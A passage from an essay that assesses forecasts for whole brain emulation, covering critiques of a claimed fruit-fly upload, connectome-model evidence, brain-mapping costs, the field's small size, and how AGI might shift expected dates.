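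Other supporters of WBE were among the critics. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* complained of "Science by Press Release" and asked the field to agree on criteria for success. A detailed rebuttal, *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, asked for the data and for signs of known brain activity, such as the pattern that tracks which way the fly is facing. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after Eon's announcement, a separate team showed that a network built from a worm's connectome could also move a virtual fly's body. A video of a fly walking convincingly is therefore weak evidence that a fly's brain is controlling the body.

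According to the rebuttal, much of the fly neuroscience community had thought a fly upload was probably decades away. Schons's range for a fly-sized brain ends in 2034. So experts disagree by a decade or more even about flies, and they will find out who was right long before anyone can check a prediction for humans.

According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years of its fly, which means by about March 2028. The McGovern Institute cites an estimate of 10 to 15 more years just to map a mouse's wiring, and Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* reports that mapping part of a mouse brain recently took nine years. Eon will very probably miss its date, unless it counts a model with guessed wiring as an emulation.

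A Stanford initiative could cause similar confusion in the early 2030s. It aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such a model could predict brain recordings very well without containing the brain's wiring, so it would be a simulation, not an emulation. Schons's timetable is harder to meet because it requires an emulation. If no one has a validated emulation of a fish or a fly by the end of 2034, the first step will be late, and the late 2040s will look too early for a human.

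## Why do the relevant specialists disagree?

People who expect a fly emulation by 2034 and people who think it is decades away have mostly read the same papers. They disagree about how much of a brain's behaviour follows from its wiring, whether anyone can tell what a neuron does from its structure, whether a model could learn as a brain does, and how fast mapping will get cheaper.

### Is a wiring diagram enough?

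Optimists think that a connectome with labelled cell types contains most of what an emulation needs. Sceptics think an emulation also needs receptors, neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond) and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). Zanichelli and colleagues treat the question as open. About 70% of the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 thought memory lies mainly in connections, but a brain needs more than its memories to produce behaviour.

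The optimists' best evidence is the 2024 fly model, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024). Each of its roughly 127,000 simple neurons adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and all have the same settings. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, with a plus or minus sign depending on the sending neuron's transmitter. The team tuned only that constant, which is the same for the whole brain. When they switched on the virtual sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also identified a known grooming circuit, and the team confirmed some new predictions about feeding by using light to activate neurons in living flies.

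The model got a surprising amount right for something so crude. But it did not fly, learn or sing, and, as Schons points out, most of the virtual brain was silent so that it would not interfere with the feeding response.

The network's silence matters because a living fly's brain is never silent. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same equations and settings to a newer map with 172,433 neurons, which includes the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord). In the silent network, sugar made the neuron that extends the mouthparts fire about twice a second. When the team gave every neuron a little random background input, the response fell to 0.35 spikes a second, too weak to pass their test.

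Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles in the fly, and wrote down the pass criteria beforehand. Seven passed. Some of the others failed for reasons the team could identify. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not drive its muscle neuron, because in the animal they communicate partly through gap junctions, direct electrical links that the map leaves out. When the team added a substitute by hand, the pathway worked.

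The model also got smell wrong. Any odour activated 68% of its Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode smells for learning, compared with 5–10% in a real fly. The main cause was that the model made one class of synapse far too strong. It also treated a major inhibitory neuron as excitatory, because software had misidentified the neuron's transmitter from the images. A recent zebrafish map reduces this risk by using molecular labels to show directly whether neurons excite or inhibit. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) reports such labels for more than 40,000 of the map's neurons, under a quarter of the 187,053 cell bodies in Harvard University's release of the data.

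A bigger model does not help if its wiring is a guess, as it was in the Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons. Each simulated neuron also had an average of only 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time, but no result from it could show whether real human wiring is enough.

Eon's virtual fly, which Shiu helped to build, is poor evidence for a different reason. A handful of brain neurons send commands such as "forward" or "turn", and trained controllers then make the simulated body walk. Eon did not simulate the nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons do this in a real fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies thinks even a random generator controlling that body could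 have looked like a fly.

Eon Systems calls the visual activity in the video somewhat "decorative" and agrees that the demonstration does not prove structure is sufficient. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company, had told it not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence". Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, replied to critics that uploading comes in levels. That standard leaves the word "upload" with little meaning, because the 2024 model would already have been a partial upload before Eon gave it a body.

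In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, presented a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which contains more than 166,000 neurons (TechSpot, *Google mapped a fly's nervous system*, 2026). More demonstrations followed within days, as people connected the map to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator admitted that it had learned one track and could not play others. Some projects trained so much extra software on top of the connectome that the wiring hardly mattered.

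Minnick and colleagues ran a fairer test in a simulated body. They trained nothing and compared the real wiring with a shuffled version in which every neuron kept its number of connections. The fly with the real wiring reached 95% of 32 odour sources behind walls, while the fly with the shuffled wiring reached 18%.

The gap is large, but it overstates the brain model's role. A hand-written rule worked out which side the odour was on, and the network supplied one number, how attractive the odour was. When the team deleted the fly's mushroom body, its centre for learning about smells, and fixed that number at 1.44, the fly found every source in the test arena. So the real wiring produced a suitable number, unlike the shuffled wiring, but a constant would have worked too.

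Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, found a clearer role for exact connections. They stimulated the neurons that start forward walking in models of two nerve cords. Many shuffled networks were more rhythmic than the real ones, so a walking-like rhythm doesn't show that a model has the right wiring. But the real networks were better at making opposing muscles alternate. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, they scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best shuffled versions scored 0.14 and 0.08. Only 9 of the 20 muscle pairs contributed to the 0.31 score, so even that model was far from producing a working set of legs.

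Comparisons like these also depend on settings that nobody has measured, such as how easily each type of cell fires. Liu (2026) showed in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that these settings can reverse the result. In a model of the mushroom body, one part of the real wiring scored 0.09 higher in memory accuracy than a shuffled version when Liu tuned each network separately. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from real flies, the shuffled version scored 0.09 higher. With the mix of active cells that the recordings imply, the model with real wiring couldn't learn at all, and since real flies do learn, the fault must be in the model. Other findings held under every method Liu tried, including that the fly's internal compass needs its real wiring.

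The fly results favour a middle position. Wiring determines a lot, and many of the failures so far come from leaving out things that researchers could measure, such as gap junctions, background activity and the sign of each neuron. But the fly models also leave out neuromodulators and glia, so nobody knows how much their absence affects the results. The omission of glia may matter. In zebrafish, glia accumulate evidence that an action is futile and then suppress the action, according to a 2019 paper by Mu and colleagues that *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025) cites. A model made only of neurons might therefore keep swimming when a real fish would stop.

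The more detail an emulation needs, the later it is likely to arrive. Under the slower hardware trend in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, simulating the chemicals inside neurons as well as their electrical behaviour delays an affordable human emulation from 2068 to 2087. Builders would also need scans that record molecules across the whole brain. Schons allows that an accurate neuron model might need hundreds of different molecular labels, which would probably push back his own dates.

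### Can anyone tell what a neuron does from its structure?

Schons and the Allen Institute both expect that builders will have to infer what many neurons do from their connections and molecules, because nobody can record every neuron in a large brain. Schons calls this approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored", although his date for human emulation depends on it.

His own figures show why. In the 1980s, researchers could sample about five cells 200 times a second. Now they can film about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which is 20,000 times as much data. Schons describes the gain as 1,000-fold, which doesn't match these numbers. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take another 860,000-fold increase. If recording keeps improving at the pace of the past 40 years, it will reach that rate in about 2080, or 2105 if the gain so far was only 1,000-fold.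 Even these dates are optimistic, because microscopes can't see neurons deep inside a large brain. An emulation in the late 2040s would have to be built without most of this data.

Some evidence suggests that inference can work. *Correlative light and electron microscopy reveals the fine circuit structure* describes a study that matched activity and wiring in the same zebrafish hindbrain. Neurons with similar shapes had similar roles in weighing what the fish sees. If that holds across the brain, researchers could record a few neurons of each shape and assume that the rest behave alike.

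A model of the fly's visual system gives evidence on both sides. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built it from the wiring of 64 cell types and trained it to detect motion. It then predicted the activity of real neurons without being trained on recordings from them. But they trained 50 versions, and Liu points out that one type of motion-sensing neuron preferred opposite directions in two clusters of those versions, even though the clusters' average errors on the task were almost the same (5.297 and 5.316). The wiring and the task were therefore not enough to determine the neuron's preferred direction. A single recording from that cell type could have settled it, so the practical question is how many such recordings a large brain would need.

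Larval zebrafish offer the most complete data for finding out. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one fish for two hours while it reacted to nine kinds of visual scene. They turned the recording into *ZAPBench*, a public contest in which a program sees a few seconds or a few minutes of activity and must predict roughly the next 30 seconds for each neuron. The score is the average difference between predicted and actual activity.

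The programs tested mostly did better than simple baselines, such as assuming that each neuron will continue at its recent average, but left plenty of room for improvement. The best ones worked directly on the video of the brain. Those that worked on each neuron's activity over time seemed to make little use of other neurons' activity, which is a problem for anyone hoping to show that connections matter.

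None of these programs is an emulation, because they learn statistical patterns and contain no information about the fish's wiring. The microscope also took only about one picture a second, and it measured calcium, which rises and falls much more slowly than a spike, so a program could rank first without getting the timing of any spike right.

### Can a model learn for more than a few minutes?

Most brain models have fixed connections. A human emulation with fixed connections might talk sensibly for a while, but like a patient who can't form new memories, it would struggle to hold down most jobs. It would meet the minimal definition of an emulation but not the stricter ones, so whether the need to model learning delays the arrival date depends on which definition a forecaster uses.

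Synapses change on several timescales. Some effects fade within seconds, others last for hours, and over days neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Optimists can point out that the rules for these changes are probably much the same in every member of a species, so researchers would only have to discover them once. But mapping a brain destroys it, so nobody can map the same brain before and after it learns something.

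Minnick and colleagues provide the best recent example of a whole-brain model that learns. They let 8,377 of its 11.75 million connections weaken whenever a punishment signal arrived while the Kenyon cells were active. Every virtual fly walked to the odour before training, but afterwards none of 20 reached it, and they turned away as real trained flies do.

At first, though, the flies had not learned anything about the odour. They avoided it just as much when the team gave the punishment without it, because most Kenyon cells were firing all the time. After the team cut the overactive class of synapse to 15% of its strength, the flies learned to avoid the odour only if they met it together with the punishment. The team also delivered the punishment signal themselves instead of letting the model's dopamine neurons produce it, and these connections could weaken but never recover.

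This improves on a fixed model, but it covers only one kind of learning in one part of the brain over a few short sessions. Long-term memory also depends on sleep, hormones and the production of new proteins, none of which the model includes. Liu's model had a longer task, learning 60 odours in sequence, and it failed when its settings matched recordings from real flies. If modelling learning over days requires detailed chemistry inside the synapse, forecasters who expect a convincing human emulation by 2050 will probably be wrong even if the scanning goes well.

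### How fast will mapping get cheaper?

The optimists have the strongest case on mapping. The Wellcome Trust's 2023 plan for a mouse connectome involved 20 electron microscopes running for about five years and 500 petabytes of images. Human correction of the software's tracing would cost $7–21 billion, more than 95% of the total, so almost any large saving had to come from that step. Schons's later figures are about five years and $100 million, compared with Wellcome's 17 years and many billions.

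Tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two that should be separate. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to fix a fly neuron, but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has far more branches. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces this human correction 80-fold by using a neural network trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognize realistic shapes. When the tracing program proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the result is, and the program rejects joins that would create an impossible shape.

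Expansion microscopy is meant to make imaging cheaper. A light microscope can't separate things closer together than about 200 nanometres, and many parts of a neuron are 10 to 20 times smaller than that. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, then let them swell together. If the tissue grows to 20 times its original width, two structures 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, far enough for an ordinary microscope to distinguish them. Technicians can also stain the swollen tissue for particular receptors and transmitters, which electron microscopes mostly miss. A cheaper scan could therefore supply some of the molecular detail that sceptics say an emulation needs.

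E11 Bio's barcodes make tracing mistakes less likely. Each neuron produces a random combination of marker proteins, which antibodies label in different colours. Twenty proteins, each either present or absent, would give about a million combinations. Software can then match distant fragments of the same neuron by colour instead of following a thin grey thread through thousands of images.

It is less clear that these methods bring the price down to $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At Schons's current price of about $1,000 to correct a rodent neuron, 70 million neurons would cost $70 billion, more than three times Wellcome's highest figure. Even with an 80-fold saving, they would cost nearly $900 million.

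PATHFINDER's speed, which Schons puts at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, gives a more favourable estimate. If that means an hour of a person's time, as the 80-fold saving suggests, a mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours, or about 3,300 working years. At $50,000 a year, that is about $160 million, which is affordable but still more than Schons's price for the whole project. To reach $100 million, software would have to take over most of the remaining correction. Schons says many experts expect that soon, and E11's barcodes might achieve it.

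Software would have to do almost all of the correction for a human connectome, which would take seven to ten million working years at PATHFINDER's present speed. Schons gets his $100 billion estimate for the first human map by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by roughly 1,000, which is close to the ratio of neurons. But imaging and storage costs depend on volume, and a human brain has two to three thousand times the volume of a mouse's. His figure may therefore be too low by a factor of two or three, unless the equipment also gets cheaper.

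Sceptics can also point to the long-run trend in mapping costs. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm in the 1980s and costs about $100 for small animals today, a tenfold drop roughly every 17 years. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to be about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Starting from $1,000 per rodent neuron, costs would fall to those levels in about 2060 for a mouse and 2110 for a human if the long-run trend continued. Forecasters who trust the recent jump more than the 40-year average will expect a mouse map about a generation sooner, in the 2030s.

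The jump deserves more weight, because it comes from tools that already exist and correction was the main expense. But official plans are more cautious. A programme the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the infrastructure for a full map by 2033. A cheap map also shows only the wiring. If nobody can infer what the neurons do, a human connectome could be finished decades before a human emulation.

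### What a small brain could settle

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy of collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same small animals to find out which details matter. This strategy could answer some of these questions much better than others.

| Question | Test in a worm, fly or fish | Would the answer apply to humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Add gap junctions, receptors, neuromodulators and glia to a model one at a time, and see which ones improve its predictions | Partly: humans probably need whatever a fish needs, but may need more |
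| Function from structure | Predict each neuron's activity from wiring and molecules, then compare with recordings from the same animal | Partly: mammals have many more cell types |
| Learning | Map trained and untrained siblings at different times after training | Least of all |
| Mapping cost | None | Only a mouse would be a good test |

The worm is the best animal for testing whether a model captures cause and effect. Boyden and Körding propose to model a whole worm, then test the model by removing an ion channel from it and comparing it with a worm gene-edited to lack the same channel. A model that only reproduced normal activity would probably fail.

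An experiment on learning in flies could be fairly cheap for this field. Schons expects each additional fly connectome to cost a few hundred thousand dollars once software handles correction. At $300,000 each, mapping 20 trained and 20 untrained flies would cost $12 million. Researchers could look for differences found only in the trained group, and repeat the comparison hours or days later. But Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. So a model that learns as well as a fly could still lack most of what a human emulation would need.

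Zebrafish will probably produce results first. Legorreta, Fleishman and Hesselink (2026), in *Whole-Brain Co-Mapping of Gene Expression and Neuronal Activity at Cellular Resolution*, combined gene expression with activity in single neurons across the brains of behaving fish, which is the kind of data needed to test whether molecules predict function. Google, Harvard and the Janelia Research Campus are finishing the wiring map of the ZAPBench fish. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* puts the fish's neuron count at about 140,000 and estimates that correcting the map will take about 35 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. ZAPBench has recordings for only about half that many neurons, so even the best dataset of its kind will have large gaps.

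Still, it will allow a direct test. If programs predict the fish's activity better with its real wiring than with a shuffled version, that will be the first evidence from a whole vertebrate brain that researchers can predict a brain's activity from its structure. The project planned to share a draft by the end of July 2026, but labs that use it early must agree not to submit papers before 1 December 2027. Most results will therefore appear in 2028 at the earliest, only a year before Schons's range for a working emulation of a brain that size begins.

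## Why do so few academics study the question?

A few hundred people work on brain emulation, but very few have published research on when it will arrive. The usual explanations for the neglect of WBE are mostly about why so few people work on it, and some of them don't explain well why even fewer study its timing.

### How many people work on emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation. Adding people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software probably brings the total to no more than 5,000. They warn that the numbers are "hard to pinpoint", and both estimates are easy to dispute.

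The figure of 500 depends on who counts as working on emulation. The Carboncopies Foundation alone has nearly 100 team members, including philosophers, writers and educators, according to its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). Schons counts about 300 members in the consortium behind the fly connectome and about 100 in the one that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Together, these three groups would account for all 500. But most of the mappers would probably say that they study circuits, and that other people might use their data for emulation.

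The figure of 5,000 looks low. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues collected addresses for their survey, they found 4,125 in three years of abstracts from a single conference. Schons writes that a few thousand laboratories produce the kinds of data needed for brain models, and most laboratories employ several people, so the figure must leave out many neuroscientists whose results an emulation would use. Even a figure several times higher would be modest next to CERN, the particle physics laboratory, which has 2,500 staff and works with over 12,000 outside scientists.

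The funding figure is more misleading. In a summary, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that worldwide spending on basic neuroscience was roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. A hasty reader could mistake this for the emulation budget, because it comes directly after the statement that everyone focused on brain emulation could fit in one workshop room.

The figure of $0.5 billion a year is probably too low even for that. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $10.5 billion on neuroscience-related projects in 2024, according to The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025). Much of that is medical research, which Schons says his team tried to exclude. But the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which concentrates on tools and technologies, had $680 million in 2023, according to its *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. That is more for one US programme than the supposed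 yearly average for the whole world. The $0.5 billion may cover only a selection of large projects.

Staff costs give a better, though rough, idea of how much money goes to emulation itself. Schons's cost estimates assume $150,000 a year per employee, so 500 full-time people would cost $75 million a year, not including equipment.

### Eleven authors in eighteen years

By a generous count, seven publications since 2008 have tried to predict when human WBE will arrive or to work out how to predict it. The count excludes interviews, blog posts, prediction websites, and surveys that produced no date.

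The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom came first. Sandberg's 2014 model, the scenarios by Eth, Foust and Whale, and Alstott's article on bottlenecks then came out close together. The last two appeared in a special issue of the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, dated 2013, which Randal Koene co-edited. Almost nothing followed for a decade, until the survey of neuroscientists and Igarashi's extrapolation in 2025. Schons's essay came out in 2026.

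After its 2023 workshop, Foresight Institute wrote that it knew of no comprehensive evaluation of WBE since 2008. The participants outlined a second roadmap and hoped to publish it in 2024. It had apparently not appeared by October 2025, when Schons called his own team's report the first comprehensive overview in roughly two decades.

The seven publications have eleven authors between them, and only Sandberg wrote more than one. The wider group is almost as small. Robin Hanson, Kenneth Hayworth, Todd Huffman and Koene attended both the 2007 workshop that led to the first roadmap and the 2023 workshop. The 2023 workshop report lists 29 participants, and six of them (Sandberg, Hayworth, Niccolò Zanichelli, Logan Collins, Michael Andregg and Michael Skuhersky) co-wrote or contributed to the 2025 report, as did McKenzie, who co-ran the survey of neuroscientists.

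For most of this period, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was the subject's one academic home. Bostrom directed it, Sandberg worked there, and it published the 2008 roadmap. The institute closed in April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

The institute's closure was a loss, but it can't explain the neglect. The long gap began a decade earlier, while the institute was open and Sandberg worked there, and three of the seven publications came out after it closed. The closure does show how precarious the subject was, because research on a question about neuroscience depended on an institute in a philosophy faculty, and neuroscientists had no equivalent.

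Private money paid for much of this work. The Future of Humanity Institute began as part of an Oxford school endowed by the technology writer James Martin. The survey of neuroscientists relied on a grant from CryoDAO, and the Fieldcrest Foundation paid for the 2025 report.

### Nobody's job

Forecasting when emulation will arrive costs little, so lack of money is a poor explanation for why so few people do it, though it is a good explanation for why so few build emulations. A single university department could pay for the gift cards given to everyone who finished the 2024 survey, which came to $5,975. It could also pay for the research by Schons and his team, which took over 3,500 hours, or about two years of one person's working time.

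A better explanation is that nobody's job requires them to predict when emulation will arrive. Neuroscientists do give dates when a funder wants them. The Wellcome Trust and the NIH, for example, both have timetables for mapping a mouse brain, and a health funder can justify such maps as tools for studying disease. No large funder has asked neuroscientists to give a date for emulating a human brain.

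The Human Brain Project came closest to taking up the question. Its official objective, as recorded by CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, was to understand the brain and "ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities". That objective is ambiguous, since a new kind of computer that used some of the brain's methods might meet it. The project's troubles then made the idea harder to fund. Participants in the 2023 workshop thought the project had damaged the credibility of the whole field. *Establishing a baseline* (Mesa, 2025) reports that the BRAIN Initiative's budget fell by more than half in two years, so a successor looks unlikely in the United States for now.

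Most neuroscientists also have no use for a date for emulation in their own work. When The Transmitter asked neuroscientists what the field should prioritise over the next ten years, many wanted more research on circuits, more precise recordings and a better understanding of natural behaviour, and just as many wanted a shift towards treatments. Emulation does not appear in the magazine's summary of the answers. A team that models 52,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex can test the model against recordings and publish it, and the result is just as useful if nobody ever emulates a whole brain.

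The people who do need a date have plans that depend on it. Those who want to be preserved would like to know how long they might have to wait. Those worried about advanced AI would like to know whether emulation could arrive in time to help, which was the stated reason for the 2023 workshop. Schons says he also started out mainly because of AI risk. This explains why there is so little research and why most of its authors and funders come from biostasis, AI safety or the study of humanity's long-term future.

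Even these groups don't always ask when emulation will arrive. The organisers of the 2023 workshop informally polled participants on when artificial general intelligence would arrive, but their report records no such poll about emulation.

### Split skills

Schons calls the recording, mapping and modelling of brains "distinct artisanal crafts" and says laboratories usually excel at one of them. OpenWorm suffered from this separation because its volunteers built models from other scientists' data and, according to Schons, had no say in what those scientists measured next.

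The same division makes forecasting harder. Schons warns that someone who lacks the context can easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, or assume a method is ready for large projects when it has worked only once. His team needed more than 50 conversations with researchers to get an overview.

This convincingly explains why good forecasts are rare, but not why bad ones are rare too. Academics often publish on questions that cross several fields when doing so can win them a grant or advance their careers. About half of the neuroscientists who answered The Transmitter's survey thought their field was becoming more fragmented, and about a quarter thought it was becoming much more interconnected, so it is unclear whether fragmentation is getting worse.

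### Science fiction and frozen heads

Supporters of WBE often blame its reputation. The 2023 workshop report says that neuroscientists remain sceptical partly because they associate emulation with science fiction, and it suggests that more positive science fiction might help. Emulation is also linked to cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures after death). *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving and reviving people, describes emulation as a long-standing idea for how revival could work.

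The evidence that embarrassment keeps academics away comes mostly from the testimony of enthusiasts, who would rather believe that than accept that their colleagues are unpersuaded. Some sceptics have scientific reasons for not studying the question. A neuroscientist who thinks that no one can infer a neuron's function from its structure would see little point in predicting when an emulation that depends on doing so will arrive.

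The 2024 survey could help separate the two. Its last section covered respondents' "familiarity & comfort with the topics discussed", and the team posted the responses online, so anyone can check whether less comfortable respondents gave later dates. The answers would probably understate any stigma, though, because the people most uncomfortable with the subject could have stopped before the end. Someone might also answer freely in an anonymous survey but still not want "uploading" on their list of publications.

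A recent event suggests that the stigma is limited, or at least that a careful title gets around it. In November 2025, Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation held a "Long-term Memory Encoding and Connectome Decoding Meetup", on reading memories from connectomes, at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting. The panel included researchers from Google and the Allen Institute, and the organisers gave $25,000 to each of four papers. Carboncopies reports that the 115-person room overflowed and that several leading neuroscientists couldn't get in. Neuroscientists will evidently attend an event run by brain preservation advocates if it is about a problem they already work on, though taking part didn't require anyone to say when a human emulation will exist.

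Reputation may therefore affect what researchers call their work more than what they do. If so, it affects forecasting more than technical progress, because a connectomics laboratory can work towards emulation without using the word, while anyone who publishes a date for human WBE has to name it.

### Who counts as an expert?

So few people study the question that anyone who wants an expert forecast has to decide whom to ask, and no choice is ideal.

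Toolmakers know their own component of WBE. At the 2023 workshop, Collins suggested that one X-ray beamline at a synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays) could image a whole human brain in about a year, though a scan good enough for tracing neurons might take longer. A working group there on glia and other neglected parts of the brain expected a complete model including them to take 50 years to develop. These estimates don't conflict, because they are about different components. But a journalist who spoke only to Collins would get a very different impression of how close WBE is than one who spoke only to the glia group.

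Toolmakers may also be too hopeful about their own tools. According to Schons, key figures behind E11 Bio's barcodes recently suggested that three years and $150 million might be enough for several mouse connectomes. He budgets $300–500 million for several, although he says optimistic assumptions could halve that.

Advocates have thought longest about how the components fit together. Carboncopies describes itself as the only organisation dedicated to WBE from data collection to validation and ethics. Yet people who have studied the whole problem still disagree about the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is a shortage of good experimental data. Carboncopies says data collection is no longer the only bottleneck, and the central challenge is now to build models from the data and check them. A forecaster who agrees with Carboncopies should give less weight to the falling cost of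 brain mapping.

Advocates also have financial reasons to be optimistic. Carboncopies says in its newsletter that the question is no longer whether emulation is becoming feasible but how quickly the field can find methods that work, and the newsletter opens with a request for donations. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that, among the 2025 report's five authors, Philip Shiu holds shares in Eon Systems and Schons owns the company that coordinated the project. People who think emulation is hopeless also rarely spend years working on it.

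Neuroscientists in general have much less at stake, which is the best reason to survey them, but few have thought about the question for long. The 2024 survey's intended length allowed about 43 seconds per question, including time to read several pages of background, and respondents had to estimate nine dates for emulations. They also rated their own expertise, but not on topics such as the cost of scanning a human brain.

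A survey could avoid some of these problems by asking specialists only about the parts they know. For example, connectomics researchers would estimate when a human wiring map will be affordable, and physiologists would estimate when anyone will be able to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. A model like Sandberg's could then combine these estimates instead of relying on his guesses. The 39 people whom Zanichelli and colleagues thank for their help include experts in recording, mapping and modelling. Paying each of them $75, as the 2024 survey paid its memory specialists, would cost less than $3,000.

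## How would advanced AI change the date?

Even a panel of specialists who each forecast their own component of WBE would leave out the effect of advanced AI, which could matter more than any of the components. If AI systems take over most scientific research in the 2030s, the pace of neuroscience today may be a poor guide to its pace in the 2040s. When a neuroscientist answers "2090", the date alone doesn't show whether she assumes that people will do all the work or has allowed for AI and expects it to help very little.

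### What the existing dates assume

Few forecasters say what they assume about AI. Neuroscientists in the 2024 survey were asked for the year by which an emulation will have existed, in a question that didn't mention AI. The title of the Metaculus question behind the November 2073 median doesn't mention it either. The Allen Institute expects human emulation in a few decades, but lists the role of AI among the things scientists still have to consider. Sandberg's 2014 model has no input for AI.

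The neuroscientists probably didn't fully account for AI in their forecasts, although a plain question about when something will happen calls for that. Their median chance of human WBE by 2075 was 10%. If they also thought AGI was 60% likely by 2050, they could give WBE at most a 17% chance (10 ÷ 60) by 2075 with AGI, even if they considered it impossible by then without AGI. That would be a low chance after at least 25 years of help from machines as capable as human researchers. Some may believe that, but it seems more likely that many thought AGI was remote or pictured laboratories much like their own. If so, 2125 is close to a forecast for a world without AGI.

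Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but doubts that this will greatly shorten the whole project. His figures already include some of the benefit, because his mapping costs assume that software will take over nearly all the correction of traced neurons. Moving his late 2040s estimate earlier because AI will trace neurons faster would therefore count the same saving twice. He doesn't give a date for what would happen if AI could do everything a human researcher does.

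*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong memo by the user djbinder, gives the clearest statement, putting WBE decades away "assuming no AGI". It takes its date mainly from Schons, so it isn't a separate estimate.

Harlan Stewart set up a prediction market on the same condition, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* It stood at 38% with only seven traders. In the comments, Daniel Eth, who co-wrote the 2014 scenarios for WBE, arrived at a much lower figure. He put the chance that WBE would arrive before 2053 and before any other kind of AGI at about 1%, and the chance of no AGI by 2053 at 40%. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.5%. Sandberg's model, which ignores AI, gives about 20% by the same year, counting the runs that never succeed.

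These three figures differ by a factor of 15, so stating the assumption alone doesn't settle much. The condition is also odd, because whatever had prevented AGI until 2053, such as a major war or a long economic collapse, might also have held back brain research.

### Which would come first

Forecasters agree much more about whether emulation or AGI will come first. On Metaculus, 434 people gave a 1% chance that emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. On a similar question, 92 forecasters gave a 0.5% chance, as of 2026, that mind uploading will happen before AGI.

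The crowd gives a 25% chance of WBE before January 2042, but only a 1% chance that WBE will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. A working human emulation would be the first route if it arrived before any other human-level AI, so at least 24 of the 25 percentage points must come from futures in which AGI arrives first. The subtraction is rough because different people answered the two questions. Still, the Metaculus median of 2073 seems to be almost entirely a forecast about a world that already has AGI, while the neuroscientists' date of 2125 probably isn't. That could explain a good part of the half-century between them.

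In Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey on digital minds, participants who mentioned WBE in their written comments also expected it to arrive late or after AGI. One consideration they raised was that WBE could come first only if countries coordinated a moratorium on AGI built with machine learning. The survey asked how likely it was that the first digital minds would arrive before AGI, and the median answer was 27.5%. This figure isn't an estimate for WBE alone, because it covers conscious computer systems of every kind, including chatbots.

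Eth gives a technical reason for expecting AGI first, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes. Neurons evolved without tidy inputs and outputs, so they probably affect one another through many "side channels" that an emulation would have to reproduce. The gap junctions missing from the fly maps may be an example. For WBE to come first, an emulation team would have to find and test all of these channels before anyone else used the same knowledge to build a simpler brain-inspired AI. Eth, who used to be much more optimistic about WBE, now gives it about a 3% chance of arriving before other kinds of AGI, mostly in futures where AGI takes a long time.

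*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses the same idea to argue against the research. It argues that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems of WBE would help people build AI without giving them an emulation. That may exaggerate how much AI developers still need from neuroscience. But if they need nothing from it, they have even less reason to wait for emulation, and AGI is still likely to come first.

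### When AGI might arrive

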